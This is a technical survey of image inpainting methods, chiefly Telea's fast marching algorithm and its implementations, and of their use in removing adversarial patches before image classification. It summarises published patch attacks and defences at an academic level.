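# Image inpainting for restoring hidden regions and defending image classifiers

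## Missing regions, adversarial patches and the repair of images before classification

Image inpainting replaces the pixels in a marked region of a picture with values inferred from the rest of the picture, or from other pictures on which a program has trained. Restorers of paintings have long done similar work by hand, and in *Image inpainting*, Bertalmio, Sapiro and colleagues (2000) set out to reproduce the restorers' basic techniques in software. Inpainting is now used to repair old photographs and to remove captions, logos or whole objects from new ones. It can also help protect image-recognition programs from attackers, who can place a printed pattern in front of a camera to make a program give the wrong answer. A defender can cut the pattern out of the picture, fill the hole, and run the program on the result.

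On Utrecht University's *Digital Image Inpainting* page, Alexandru Telea presents a restoration of a photograph of Abraham Lincoln taken on a glass plate that later cracked. Telea published a quick filling algorithm in 2004 based on the fast marching method, an older technique that visits pixels in order of their distance from a boundary. The first step in the restoration was to draw the crack's outline by hand. This drawing is the mask, a map the same size as the photograph with a 1 at every pixel to replace and a 0 everywhere else. The pixels marked 1 form the hole, written Ω, and its edge is the boundary ∂Ω. Unlike an ordinary filter such as a blur, which treats the whole picture alike, inpainting changes only Ω and assumes everything outside it is undamaged. The result therefore depends heavily on the mask. Good pixels inside the outline are lost, and any sliver of crack left outside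 it is treated as valid image data and can spread into the fill.

Even with a perfect mask, the surroundings do not determine what belongs in Ω. A hole in the wall of a hotel room may have hidden bare plaster, a light switch or the corner of a painting, and the visible wall fits all of them. Black, Keshavarz and Souvenir (2020), in *Evaluation of Image Inpainting for Classification and Retrieval*, call the task ill-posed for this reason. Every method has to add an assumption, for instance that brightness varies smoothly or that textures repeat. A convincing result can also differ from the true one. *Perceptually Motivated Method for Image Inpainting Comparison* (2019) reports a test in which people chose the more realistic of two versions of a picture. For a photograph of a splashing sea, they preferred the fills of two human artists to the untouched original.

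### From pixels to labels

An image classifier is a function f that takes pixel values and returns one score for each possible label. In a neural network, the pixels pass through many layers of arithmetic, whose weights come from training on labelled pictures. The last layer produces the scores, and a step called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to one, which people read as probabilities. The prediction is the label with the highest score, written argmax f(x) for a picture x. Most experiments on adversarial patches use ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose best-known contest has 1,000 labels.

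Image search uses the same kind of network but takes the output of a layer before the label scores. This output is a long list of numbers called a feature vector, and the search looks for stored pictures with similar vectors. Black and colleagues took the vectors from the last pooling layer of ResNet-18, a small and common network, and scaled each to length one. They ranked 100,000 stored pictures by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Search is a more sensitive test of a fill than classification because any shift in the vector can reorder the results, whereas a label changes only when another score overtakes the top one.

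### Adversarial patches

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model err. In the form that researchers studied first, the attacker changes nearly every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Given a wrong label ŷ, the attacker looks for a picture x̂ that makes log P(ŷ | x̂) as large as possible while no pixel value moves by more than a small ε. An adversarial patch drops the limit on how much a pixel may change and limits where the change may happen:

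x' = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

Here x is the original picture, p is the attacker's pattern, m is a mask that is 1 under the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The pattern replaces the original pixels only where m is 1.

The formula implies that nothing of x survives under the patch, so a repair has to infer those pixels and cannot recover them by subtracting noise. Every pixel outside the patch is unchanged, and inpainting was made to fill in a region from intact surroundings. By contrast, faint noise over the whole image leaves no clean pixels to infer from.

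Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, made patches that work in scenes the attacker has never seen. They optimised the pattern over many pictures at once:

p̂ = argmax over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The operator A pastes the patch p into picture x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size, and the expectation E averages over random choices of x, l and t. Because the pattern has to succeed on average, it cannot depend on one background or viewing angle. In Brown and colleagues' demonstration, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a sticker made on a standard colour printer beside the fruit, the label became "toaster" with 99% confidence. Such patches have to be fairly large, though. Hayes, in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, reports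 success above 90% for patches covering a tenth of the picture. Against a phone app that Brown and colleagues had not trained on, the sticker worked only when it filled a significant part of the view.

Faint noise spread over a whole image can still fool classifiers after printing, according to earlier work cited by Brown and colleagues. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) therefore goes too far in ruling out physical attacks with such noise on the ground that changes of angle and lighting destroy its effect. Printability is often given as the main difference between patches and faint noise, but the practical advantage of a patch is that the attacker need not control the rest of the scene. A sticker on a road sign is also unlikely to alarm anyone. McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) observe in *Minority Reports Defense* that signs with stickers are common, people still understand them, and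 nobody hurries to clean them.

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, asked how small an adversarial patch could be. They replaced a square of 42 × 42 pixels in pictures of 299 × 299, about 2% of the area, and kept it near the corners, away from the main object. Their procedure raises the score of the target label while lowering that of the label currently scoring highest. With a separate pattern for each picture and position, 98% of attempts changed the label given by the network Inception v3. However, shifting one of these patterns by a single pixel restored the original label, and the pixel values could lie outside the range of a real image. Karmon and colleagues also trained patterns to work across pictures and kept them to displayable values. These still changed the label in 79% of attempts, though the researchers did not test them in print.

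Brown and colleagues argue that a patch works because it is more salient to the network than any real object, so it outweighs the rest of the scene in the classification. Karmon and colleagues disagree, having tested this explanation by computing which pixel changes would restore the original label. If the patch alone caused the error, the changes should have been concentrated there, but in some pictures most of the correction fell elsewhere. A defence that looks for the patch wherever the network is most sensitive depends on Brown and colleagues' explanation being right.

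Adversarial patches still threaten newer networks, although old patches are much less effective against them. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) pasted ten existing patches, which other researchers had optimised against three older networks, into ImageNet pictures. The accuracy of ResNet-18, one of those three, fell from 76% to 30%. The accuracy of ViT-B/16, a transformer the patches were not made for, fell only from 85% to 83%, but this is little evidence of how it would handle a patch made for it. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) trained a new patch for each of eleven current models that locate people in pictures, including compact vision-language models. Depending on the model, the patch hid the person in 9% to 78% of the pictures counted.

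### Repair before classification

*IPG* (2025), a paper on generating adversarial patches, sorts defences into three groups: certified methods, which come with a mathematical guarantee; robust training, which changes the model; and detection and removal, which includes inpainting. *DisPatch* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that some patch detectors only reject the picture. Repair is more ambitious because the goal is to get the answer that the classifier would have given for the clean picture.

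A repair system first localises the patch, usually by giving each pixel or block a suspicion score. It then applies a threshold to the scores to make a mask and tidies the mask's shape. Finally, it fills in the masked region and passes the repaired image to the classifier.

Each step can fail. Localisation can miss the patch, or wrongly flag a harmless logo or the face of the dog that the classifier should identify. A mask that is too tight leaves the edge of the patch behind, and one that is too generous removes parts of the object. Inpainting may smear leftover patch pixels across the hole or invent something that suggests another label. The classifier may also mislabel a reasonable fill because it saw few such pictures in training, in addition to the errors it makes on clean photographs. Success rates multiply across steps, so if a system finds 90% of patches, the classifier is right on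 80% of the pictures where the patch was found, and every missed patch fools the classifier, then 72% of the answers are right. That figure alone is not enough to tell which step to improve.

Hayes, who built an early patch defence on Telea's algorithm, separates non-blind repair, in which the defence receives the true location of the patch, from blind repair, in which it has to find the patch itself. No real system receives the true location, but non-blind experiments are still useful because they test the fill alone and give a rough upper bound on what the same fill can achieve with an imperfect mask. They do not measure false alarms, because the true mask of a clean image is empty and nothing changes. A blind system may mistakenly remove part of a clean image.

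McCoyd and colleagues point out that a defender who knew the patch's location could cover it with a uniform grey rectangle, leaving the attacker no influence on the classifier's input. In this non-blind case, inpainting is useful only if the classifier does better on a filled hole than on a grey one, which only experiments can establish.

What the defence needs from the fill is the right label. Hayes writes the goal as argmax f(h(x')) = argmax f(x), where h is the whole repair procedure, and chose Telea's method for its speed, remarking that fidelity to the original is "not exactly the same" as rendering the patch harmless. If the patch sat on a patch of sky above a sailing boat, any dull blue will do, however wrong the clouds. If it covered the mast, a smooth fill may score well pixel by pixel and still lose the feature that mattered. (The equation asks only for the label of the clean picture,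 which may itself be wrong.)

### Measuring the mask, the fill and the label

The usual measure of a mask's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the number in either. It ranges from 0 to 1, but can be misleading when used to evaluate a defence. For a patch of 50 × 50 pixels, a 70 × 70 mask that covers it completely has an IoU of only 0.51, while a 50 × 40 mask inside the patch scores 0.80 and leaves a fifth of the attacker's pattern visible.

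For the fill, researchers compare the result with the original picture. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, starts from the mean squared error (MSE) between the two, with MAX the largest possible pixel value, 255 in ordinary images:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

The unit is the decibel, and higher is better. At 20 dB the typical error is a tenth of the full brightness range, and each halving of the error adds about 6 dB. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows a and b taken from the same place in the two pictures:

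SSIM(a, b) = (2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐb + c₂) / ((μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂))

The μ terms are average brightnesses, the σ² terms are variances, σₐb is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical pictures and falls when brightness, contrast or pattern differs.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures whose highest-scoring label is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose correct label is among the five highest-scoring. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that the contest allows five guesses because each photograph carries a single label even when it shows several objects, so with only one guess a program could name an object that was there and still be marked wrong.

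Inpainting methods with similar image-quality scores can differ widely in how accurately a classifier labels their fills. With 40% of each picture hidden, Black and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.750 for Telea's method and 0.751 for DF-Net, a neural network that learned to fill holes from a large set of photographs. Top-5 accuracy on the same fills was 59% for Telea's method and 80% for DF-Net. PSNR and SSIM scores are therefore weak evidence that a fill will help defend a classifier.

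Object detectors return boxes with confidence values, so they need a different score. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. A box commonly counts as right if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. Lowering the confidence threshold finds more objects but usually lets in more false boxes. Average precision summarises this trade-off as the area under the precision-recall curve for one object class, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over classes.

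Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, so it depends on how that goal is defined. The single-picture patches of Karmon and colleagues succeeded in 98% of attempts when any wrong label counted, 91% when the target label had to rank first, and 79% when it also had to reach 90% confidence. Hayes uses "adversarial accuracy" for the share of pictures that fool the classifier, so a high value is bad for the defender. "Reconstructed accuracy" is the share of only those pictures that are classified correctly after repair.

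A patch can also do harm just by covering something. To isolate this effect, Liang and colleagues put a plain grey square of the same size on each person, then counted the adversarial patch's successes only among pictures in which the model still found the person under the grey. Without this correction, models that draw tight boxes look weaker than they are, because covering the torso reduces their overlap more. An attack that works on a model also may not work on the product built around it. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, studied commercial traffic-sign systems, which can keep a sign in memory after detecting it, and found that success rates for the model alone could differ from those for the whole system by about 50 percentage points.

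## Telea's fast marching method, step by step

To fill a hole from its edge inwards, a program has to decide what order to process the pixels in and what value to give each one. Telea (2004), in *An Image Inpainting Technique Based on the Fast Marching Method*, took the order from an algorithm for tracking moving fronts and computed each value as a weighted average of nearby pixels. The order depends only on the shape of the mask, so the program fills any two photographs with the same mask in the same order.

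Telea wanted a method that was easy to program. The better methods of the time modelled the flow of colour into the hole with partial differential equations, which took minutes to solve for a single picture. Their published descriptions also left out thresholds and other details programmers needed. Telea published complete pseudocode, and the finished program was about 500 lines of C++.

### Distance from the boundary

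Suppose that the boundary ∂Ω starts to move into the hole at a speed of one pixel per unit of time, always at right angles to itself. Let T be the time at which it reaches each point. Because the speed is 1, T is also the distance from the original boundary, and it satisfies the Eikonal equation:

|∇T| = 1 in Ω, with T = 0 on ∂Ω

The gradient ∇T is a vector of T's rates of change across and down the picture. It points directly away from the boundary, in the direction in which T grows fastest. The equation fixes its length at 1, so moving one pixel in that direction adds 1 to T. Points with equal T form contours, which are the successive outlines of the shrinking hole. ∇T is perpendicular to these contours, so it also gives the normal N, the direction in which the front travels.

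Sethian (1996) developed the fast marching method in *A fast marching level set method for monotonically advancing fronts*. It applies to fronts that only move forward, such as the surface of a microchip's coating as a developer dissolves it. In Sethian's version, the speed F can vary from place to place, and the equation is |∇T|F = 1. Telea kept F at 1 everywhere but suggested varying it later so that the program could do more work in detailed parts of a picture.

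Telea preferred this algorithm to the many others that compute distances because it keeps an explicit list of the pixels on the moving front and always provides the next pixel to fill. Filling the pixels nearest the edge of the damage first also imitates restorers, who work inwards.

### The loop

Every pixel carries a distance T, a grey value I and one of three flags. A KNOWN pixel has a final T and a grey value. A BAND pixel lies on the front, and its T may still change. An INSIDE pixel is one that the front has not reached. At the start, the boundary pixels are BAND with T = 0, the rest of the intact picture is KNOWN, and the hole is INSIDE with T = 1,000,000 as a stand-in for infinity. The BAND pixels go into a heap, a structure that always has the smallest T on top. Telea and Sethian call this set of pixels the narrow band. The program repeats five steps until the band is empty:

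1. Take the pixel with the smallest T out of the band and flag it KNOWN.
2. Look at its neighbours above, below, left and right, and change any INSIDE flag among them to BAND.
3. Give each pixel that has just joined the band its grey value.
4. Compute T for every neighbour that is not yet KNOWN, including any that already had a provisional T.
5. Put those neighbours into the band at the place their new T requires.

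*Fast marching inpainting* describes pyheal, a Python version of the method, and notes that a mask with several separate holes needs no extra code. The boundary pixels of all the holes share one band, and the fronts advance together.

### Arrival times on a grid

On a grid of pixels, step 4 has only the four neighbours to work from. Let a be the smaller of the T values to the left and right, and b the smaller of those above and below. The differences T − a and T − b then approximate the two components of ∇T, and the Eikonal equation becomes a quadratic:

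(T − a)² + (T − b)² = 1

T = (a + b + √(2 − (a − b)²)) / 2

Mathematicians call this scheme upwind because it uses only neighbours that the front has already passed.

A hole pixel in a corner, with boundary pixels to its left and above it, has two neighbours with T = 0, so its own T is √2/2 = 0.707. This is its exact distance from the diagonal line through the two neighbours' centres, whereas counting steps along the grid would give 1. Further in, a pixel with neighbours at 0.707 and 1 gets T = (1.707 + √(2 − 0.086))/2 = 1.545. If the boundary there is straight apart from a single diagonal step, the true distance is 1.414, so the estimate is about 9% too high. This error rarely matters, because T only sets the filling order and helps to set the weights.

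The quadratic's other root has a minus sign before the square root. In the 1.545 case it is 0.162, which is earlier than either neighbour, and a front cannot arrive at a pixel before it reaches the pixels it came through. If a and b differ by more than 1, neither root is later than both neighbours. The front must then have come from one side only, and T is the smaller neighbour's value plus 1.

Older methods for solving the Eikonal equation sweep the whole grid repeatedly until the values settle. Fast marching needs only one pass, as Sethian proved. If A is the smallest T in the band, then when the program accepts A and recomputes the neighbours, none of them can come out below A, because the quadratic always gives a pixel a larger T than the neighbours it depends on. Later steps therefore can't lower an accepted value. The remaining work is finding the smallest entry, which a heap keeps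 fast even when the band is long.

### The value of one pixel

Let p be the pixel that has just joined the band, and B_ε(p) the pixels with known values within a radius ε of it. Each such pixel q makes a prediction for p by extending its own brightness in a straight line:

I_q(p) = I(q) + ∇I(q)·(p − q)

Here ∇I(q) is the gradient of the picture at q, meaning how fast the brightness changes there and in which direction. If q has grey value 100, lies one pixel from p, and the picture brightens by 10 per pixel towards p, then q predicts 110. The new value is the weighted average of all the predictions:

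I(p) = Σ w(p,q) [I(q) + ∇I(q)·(p − q)] / Σ w(p,q)

Both sums run over the pixels q in B_ε(p). The weight is a product of three factors, w = dir · dst · lev:

dir(p,q) = N(p) · (p − q)/|p − q|

dst(p,q) = d₀² / |p − q|²

lev(p,q) = T₀ / (1 + |T(p) − T(q)|)

The constants d₀ and T₀ are both 1, the spacing between pixels. The direction factor, dir, is the cosine of the angle between the front's direction of travel and the line from q to p. It equals 1 for a pixel straight behind p and 0 for one directly to the side, so colour moves into the hole mainly at right angles to the boundary. The distance factor, dst, is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between q and p, so pixels further away have less influence. The level factor, lev, gives more weight to pixels on or near the same contour of T as p. Telea chose the three factors to model how a restorer paints a spot with short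 strokes that bring in nearby colour.

Suppose the boundary is straight, p lies one pixel inside it, and p's neighborhood contains only three known pixels, all with T = 0.

| Position of q | Distance from p | dir | dst | lev | w | Grey value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagonal, left | 1.414 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.177 | 140 |
| Straight behind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Diagonal, right | 1.414 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.177 | 100 |

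The weights add up to 0.854. With no gradients, the new value is (0.177 × 140 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.177 × 100)/0.854 = 108.3. The pixel straight behind p has 59% of the total weight and each diagonal pixel has 21%. All three have the same lev, so it cancels when the sum is divided by the total weight. If brightness at the pixel straight behind p increases by 10 per pixel towards p, that pixel's estimate for p becomes 110, and the result rises to 114.1.

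The gradient term helps where brightness changes gradually, but it can cause large errors at a sharp edge. If the gradient in the example were 100 per pixel, the prediction from the middle pixel would be 200 and p would come out at 166.9, brighter than anything around it. A plain average with positive weights always stays within the range of the pixels it averages. Hocking, Holding and Schönlieb (2017), in *Numerical analysis of shell-based geometric image inpainting algorithms and their semi-implicit extension*, attribute the bright and dark spots in Telea's fills to values outside that range, which the gradient term makes possible. They study a family of methods that fill a hole in successive shells, of which Telea's is the earliest they know. They suggest these spots may be why the later methods in the family all dropped the gradient term.

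Weights fall off quickly with distance. A pixel two steps straight behind p, just outside the boundary pixels, has dir = 1, dst = 1/4 and lev = 1/3, so w = 0.083, a sixth of the weight of the pixel between it and p. With dir alone, the two would count equally. Telea found that dst and lev made little difference for radii up to about six pixels, where every pixel in the neighbourhood is fairly close to p. On a ring-shaped hole more than 30 pixels thick, dir alone gave the blurriest fill, adding either dst or lev sharpened it somewhat, and all three together looked best. Telea judged these results by eye and gave no error measurements.

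### Distances on both sides, the radius and colour

The level factor compares T at p with T at q, and many of the q lie outside the hole, where the loop leaves T at zero. Telea therefore runs fast marching twice before the filling starts, once inwards across the hole and once outwards into the intact picture. The outward run stops when T exceeds ε, since no pixel further away can contribute. The distances outside then get a minus sign:

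T(p) = T_in(p) if p is in Ω, and −T_out(p) otherwise

The sign makes T increase steadily across the boundary instead of falling to zero there and rising again, which would make the direction of ∇T at the boundary meaningless.

Telea computes N from this finished field. Computing it while the front is still moving proved unstable, because a pixel on the front may have too few neighbours with a final T. Before taking differences, the program smooths T with a 3 × 3 tent filter, a local average that gives the centre pixel the most weight. Without smoothing, the normals can change sharply from one pixel to the next, because the mask's square pixels give it a jagged edge.

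The user chooses the radius ε. Telea recommends 3 to 10 pixels, which suits the usual hole thickness of less than 15 pixels, and used 12 for one thicker hole. A larger radius helps with thick holes, but it blurs sharp details and takes longer because it includes more pixels. A radius of 3 includes up to 28 other pixels, and a radius of 10 includes up to 316. *Fast marching inpainting* advises a radius close to the thickness of the hole, and pyheal's default is 5.

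For a colour picture, the program repeats the calculation separately for red, green and blue. The weights depend only on the mask, so they are the same in all three channels. Without the gradient term, each filled pixel is therefore a mixture of nearby colours, but the mixture may be a colour that appears nowhere in the picture, such as purple where red borders blue. The gradient term acts on each channel separately and can also shift the hue.

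### The printed pseudocode and the programs in use

The printed pseudocode implements a different method from the one in the formulas. In the routine that fills a pixel, r is the vector from p to q, while the formulas use p − q. This reversal does not affect the weighting, because every w changes sign and the signs cancel in the division, but it makes the gradient term subtract the expected change in brightness instead of adding it. The pseudocode also estimates the gradient as I(k+1, l) − I(k−1, l), a difference across two pixels, without halving it. In the example, the prediction from the pixel straight behind p would then be 80, and the result would be 96.6, darker than all three known pixels. Hocking and colleagues restate the formula with the difference halved.

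The listing of the routine that computes T has a wrong index. When only the vertical or only the horizontal neighbour is KNOWN, T should be that neighbour's value plus 1. In one of these two cases, the listing uses T(i1, j2) instead of T(i2, j2), so it takes the value of a diagonal pixel.

The filling routine also tests for a flag called OUTSIDE, which the paper never defines but which seems from context to mean pixels without a known value. On that reading, p passes the test, because step 2 flags it as BAND before step 3 fills it. The program then includes p in its own neighbourhood at distance zero and divides by zero. Telea mentions that admitting only KNOWN pixels gives visually identical results, and this alternative avoids the problem. Telea also released a working program, which presumably produced the published pictures, so these slips give little reason to doubt the paper's results.

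Most people who use the method today rely on existing code, often from OpenCV, an open-source computer vision library. OpenCV's *Inpainting* documentation still lists Telea's algorithm as one of two choices, beside one based on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. OpenCV's code takes r from q to p, as in the formulas, and has the right index in the distance routine. But where the pixels on both sides are known, it computes the image gradient by multiplying their difference by 2 instead of by one half, which makes the gradient four times too large. In *Question of Telea Inpaint Source Code*, a post on OpenCV's forum, a programmer asked whether this was a bug or a deliberate choice.

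The factor hardly affects the picture, because of what the code does next. It adds up the weighted gradient terms into two totals, J_x for the horizontal part and J_y for the vertical, and computes:

I(p) = Σ w I(q) / Σ w + (J_x + J_y) / √(J_x² + J_y²)

The last fraction always lies between −√2 and √2, however steep the gradient, so the correction can change a pixel by at most 1.41 grey levels out of 255. It also has the wrong sign, because the code subtracts each term from J_x and J_y instead of adding it. In the example, OpenCV would lower the plain average by 1, whereas the formula raises it by almost 6.

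| Version | Value of p in the example with a gradient of 10 |
| --- | --- |
| Telea, formula | 114.1 |
| Telea, printed pseudocode taken literally | 96.6 |
| OpenCV, before rounding | 107.3 |
| pyheal | 108.3 |

OpenCV's version is in effect a weighted average with a small shift of up to 1.41. Few people would notice the shift in ordinary 8-bit pictures. But OpenCV also accepts single-channel pictures with floating-point values, and if those run from 0 to 1, the shift can be larger than the whole range from black to white. This may explain a complaint from astronomy, where images come as floating-point numbers. According to a comment in tw_source_finder, a program that adapts pyheal for such images, OpenCV's method occasionally fills in with speckles and the adapted code does not seem to.

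Pyheal leaves out the image gradient and uses the plain average. *Fast marching inpainting* reports that this made the program six times faster, with results that were good enough but less smooth. OpenIMAJ, a Java library from the University of Southampton, also uses the plain average. In an experiment, "Telea's method" may therefore mean any of several calculations, and most of these programs compute something closer to the plain average than to the formula with the gradient term.

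All three programs also take the absolute value of dir, which the paper's formula does not. This matters most in thin cracks. Suppose p is the leftmost pixel of a crack three pixels wide, with grey value 100 on the left and 200 on the right. The known pixel on the left has weight 0.5. The one on the right lies ahead of the front, so its dir is −1 and its weight is −0.056. With these two pixels alone, the formula gives 87.5, which is below both grey values. Taking the absolute value gives 110, which is between them. If the crack is only one pixel wide, T is zero on both sides, so N and every weight are zero. OpenCV and pyheal avoid dividing by zero by substituting a tiny positive number for dir, so the weights depend only on distance and level.

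OpenCV and pyheal also handle distance differently. They compute distances outside the hole in advance, but inside it they compute T and its gradient during the filling, which Telea had found unstable. Neither smooths T. They reduce the risk of instability by taking a one-sided difference wherever a neighbour has no T yet. Both also compute T once for each pixel and never revise it, so they skip part of step 4. This has little effect in OpenCV, because its quadratic may use BAND neighbours as well as KNOWN ones, and the corner pixel from the earlier example still gets 0.707.

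Pyheal uses only KNOWN neighbours to compute T. It computes T for a pixel as soon as the first of its four neighbours becomes KNOWN, so the quadratic never has a second neighbour to use. The code for the quadratic is correct but has no effect, and T is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from the boundary, so the corner pixel gets 1. This probably affects the fill very little, because ∇T still points the right way along straight edges, even diagonal ones. But around corners that jut into the hole, the contours are angular when they should be round.

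### Speed

On an 800 MHz computer, Telea's program took less than 3 seconds to repair an 800 × 600 colour picture with about 15% of its pixels missing. It filled about 72,000 pixels, at a rate of at least 24,000 a second. An available implementation of Bertalmio and colleagues' method took between 2.5 and 3 minutes on the same picture and computer, at least 50 times as long, and the results looked nearly identical. But that implementation was not optimised, so the ratio partly reflects code quality. Utrecht University's page on Telea's method gives a speed advantage of about a factor of ten, which may be a fairer figure. The page also reports real-time performance on 1000 × 1000 pictures.

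The method is fast because it visits each missing pixel once. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the hole, apart from the small amount of time spent keeping the band sorted, while the older method keeps updating the whole hole until the values settle. The filling is hard to speed up in Python because pixels on the front depend on those filled before them, so the usual whole-array operations do not apply. *Crate inpaint*, a Rust translation of pyheal, reports running more than 30 times faster than pyheal, which takes 0.6 seconds on a sample picture.

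### Why thick holes blur

Telea names blur as the method's main limitation. It becomes noticeable in holes thicker than 10 to 15 pixels, especially where a sharp edge meets the hole's boundary at a shallow angle. Telea attributes the blur to the method being local and linear. It is local because each value comes from a small neighbourhood, and linear because that value is a weighted sum of nearby values, with weights that do not depend on the picture. The method therefore cannot assign a pixel to one side of an edge or the other.

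The effect is easy to follow in the simplified case with three neighbours and no gradient term. Let a vertical edge between black (0) and white (100) run into a hole with a horizontal boundary. Using the shares from before, 59% from straight behind and 21% from each diagonal, the four pixels around the edge change as follows:

| Row | Two pixels left of the edge | One left | One right | Two right |
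| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| First row of the hole | 0 | 21 | 79 | 100 |
| Second row | 4 | 29 | 71 | 96 |

Each row averages earlier rows that are themselves averages, so the smear widens with depth. Its width grows with the square root of the depth, just as the spread of a random walk grows with the square root of the number of steps. Hocking and colleagues use this connection in their analysis. Five rows in, brightness rises from 10% to 90% of its full value over about 4 pixels, and 25 rows in, over about 8. A larger radius widens the smear because it includes pixels further to the side.

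Texture disappears even faster than edges. If neighbouring pixels vary independently, as in sand or film grain, the same three weights reduce the variation by a third in the first row alone. Once the front has moved more than ε pixels into the hole, no original pixel lies within the radius, so with ε = 5 the program fills everything from the sixth row inwards using only values it computed earlier.

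Telea's method can also bend edges, since nothing in its weights could make it carry them into the hole at the correct angles, as it does according to Utrecht University's page. The normal N and the distances T come from the mask alone, and only the gradient term contains any information about an edge's direction. Hocking and colleagues tested the method with a radius of 3 pixels on lines that crossed a hole at 63° and 73° to the horizontal. It continued both lines at right angles to the boundary, blurring the ends and failing to join them. Coherence transport, a later method whose weights follow the edges in the picture, joined the line at 63°. In another of their examples, Telea's method left blurred and broken edges even though the hole was very thin.

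These results seem to conflict with Telea's nearly identical fills on the cracked photograph of Lincoln, but the tests differ. A crack through a soft portrait mostly crosses smooth areas, where any local average looks right, whereas errors of direction are easy to see in a thin line on a plain background. Hocking had encountered the problem in industry, at Gener8, a company that converted films to 3D. Programmers there had written several variants of Telea's algorithm without having heard of it. The holes they filled were typically very thin and the results were generally adequate, but the bent edges puzzled them.

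The order of filling also causes errors. Fronts enter the hole from all sides and meet in the middle, and each pixel takes its value from whichever front reaches it first. Hocking and colleagues used a newer method with the same nearest-first order, and in one of their examples a picture frame that should have crossed the hole stopped abruptly inside it. A visible seam can also form where fronts with different colours meet.

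Adversarial patches are much thicker than the scratches and lettering Telea designed the method for. Even the small 42-pixel squares used by Karmon and colleagues are about three times the thickness at which blur becomes noticeable, and the centre of each square is 21 pixels from the nearest intact part of the picture.

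## Other ways of filling a hole

Telea's method blurs thick holes because its weights don't depend on what the picture shows. Other methods avoid the blur by using more information. Some follow the edges that run into the hole, some copy texture from elsewhere in the picture, and the newest rely on what a network has learned from other pictures.

### Equations that carry edges inwards

An isophote is a line of equal grey value, such as the outline of a shadow. The method that Bertalmio, Sapiro and colleagues published in 2000 continues isophotes smoothly into the hole. The isophote through a pixel runs at right angles to the gradient ∇I, in the direction ∇⊥I = (−∂I/∂y, ∂I/∂x). The method also needs the Laplacian ΔI, which on a grid is the sum of a pixel's four neighbours minus four times the pixel itself. The program changes the grey values in the hole a little at a time according to

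∂I/∂t = ∇⊥I · ∇ΔI

and stops when the right-hand side reaches zero. The Laplacian is then constant along each isophote, so an edge that is sharp outside the hole should stay sharp inside it.

A simpler equation, ΔI = 0, would make every missing pixel the average of its four neighbours. *Navier-Stokes, Fluid Dynamics, and Image and Video Inpainting* (Bertalmío, Bertozzi and Sapiro, 2001) explains that this is not enough, because an equation of first or second order can typically match either the grey values or the directions of the isophotes at the hole's boundary, but not both. As a result, either edges in the image kink or the brightness jumps at the boundary.

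They also noticed that the stopping condition, ∇⊥I · ∇ΔI = 0, describes the steady flow of a two-dimensional fluid without viscosity. In this analogy the isophotes are the paths of the fluid, v = ∇⊥I is its velocity, and w = ΔI is its vorticity, a measure of local spin. Methods for simulating fluids therefore apply to pictures:

∂w/∂t + v · ∇w = ν ∇ · (g(|∇w|) ∇w)

ΔI = w in Ω, with I equal to the known picture on ∂Ω

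The first equation carries w along the isophotes. Its right-hand side smooths w by an amount that depends on the viscosity ν, and the function g can reduce the smoothing where w changes steeply. The second equation recovers the grey values from w. The program alternates between the two equations, typically 300 times. It took a few seconds on an ordinary PC.

Without viscosity, the hole's boundary does not determine a unique fill. Bertalmío and colleagues constructed bull's-eye patterns that could sit anywhere inside the hole and still satisfy the equation, without affecting the boundary. Enough viscosity leaves only one solution, but its smoothing can blur sharp edges in the image. Bertalmío and colleagues did not attempt to fill in textures.

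OpenCV's Navier–Stokes option fills the hole in fast marching order and computes one weighted average per pixel, with weights that depend on the direction of the local gradient, rather than solving the Navier–Stokes equations. Experiments that use this option therefore test a close relative of Telea's method. Black and colleagues ran both methods in OpenCV on a 512 × 512 picture with 40% of its pixels missing and measured similar times of 0.154 seconds for the Navier–Stokes option and 0.138 seconds for Telea's method.

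### Coherence transport

Bornemann and März, in *Fast Image Inpainting Based on Coherence Transport* (2007), kept the fast marching order and the single pass but changed the weights. Where Telea's direction factor follows the normal to the boundary, coherence transport follows the estimated direction of the edge at p, a unit vector g(p):

w(p,q) = (1/|p − q|) · exp(−(μ²/2ε²) · (g⊥(p) · (p − q))²)

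The vector g⊥ is perpendicular to g, so g⊥ · (p − q) is the distance from q to the line through p along the edge. With a radius ε of 5 pixels and μ = 25, a pixel one unit off that line has about four millionths of the weight of a pixel on the line at the same distance from p. A vertical black-and-white edge entering the hole therefore stays sharp, whereas Telea's weights blur it.

The program uses the gradients of the known pixels around p to find g, the direction in which brightness changes least. The constant μ depends on how clearly one direction stands out. In a flat area, μ is small and the new value is close to an average weighted only by distance.

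The pixel grid limits which angles the method can follow. Within a radius of 3, the neighbours of a pixel lie at only five angles between horizontal and vertical: 0°, 27°, 45°, 63° and 90°. This helps explain why coherence transport could join the 63° line in the test by Hocking and colleagues. An edge at any other angle has no neighbouring pixels exactly along it and tends to bend towards one of these five. The method still cannot reproduce texture, because it carries inwards only what it finds at the rim.

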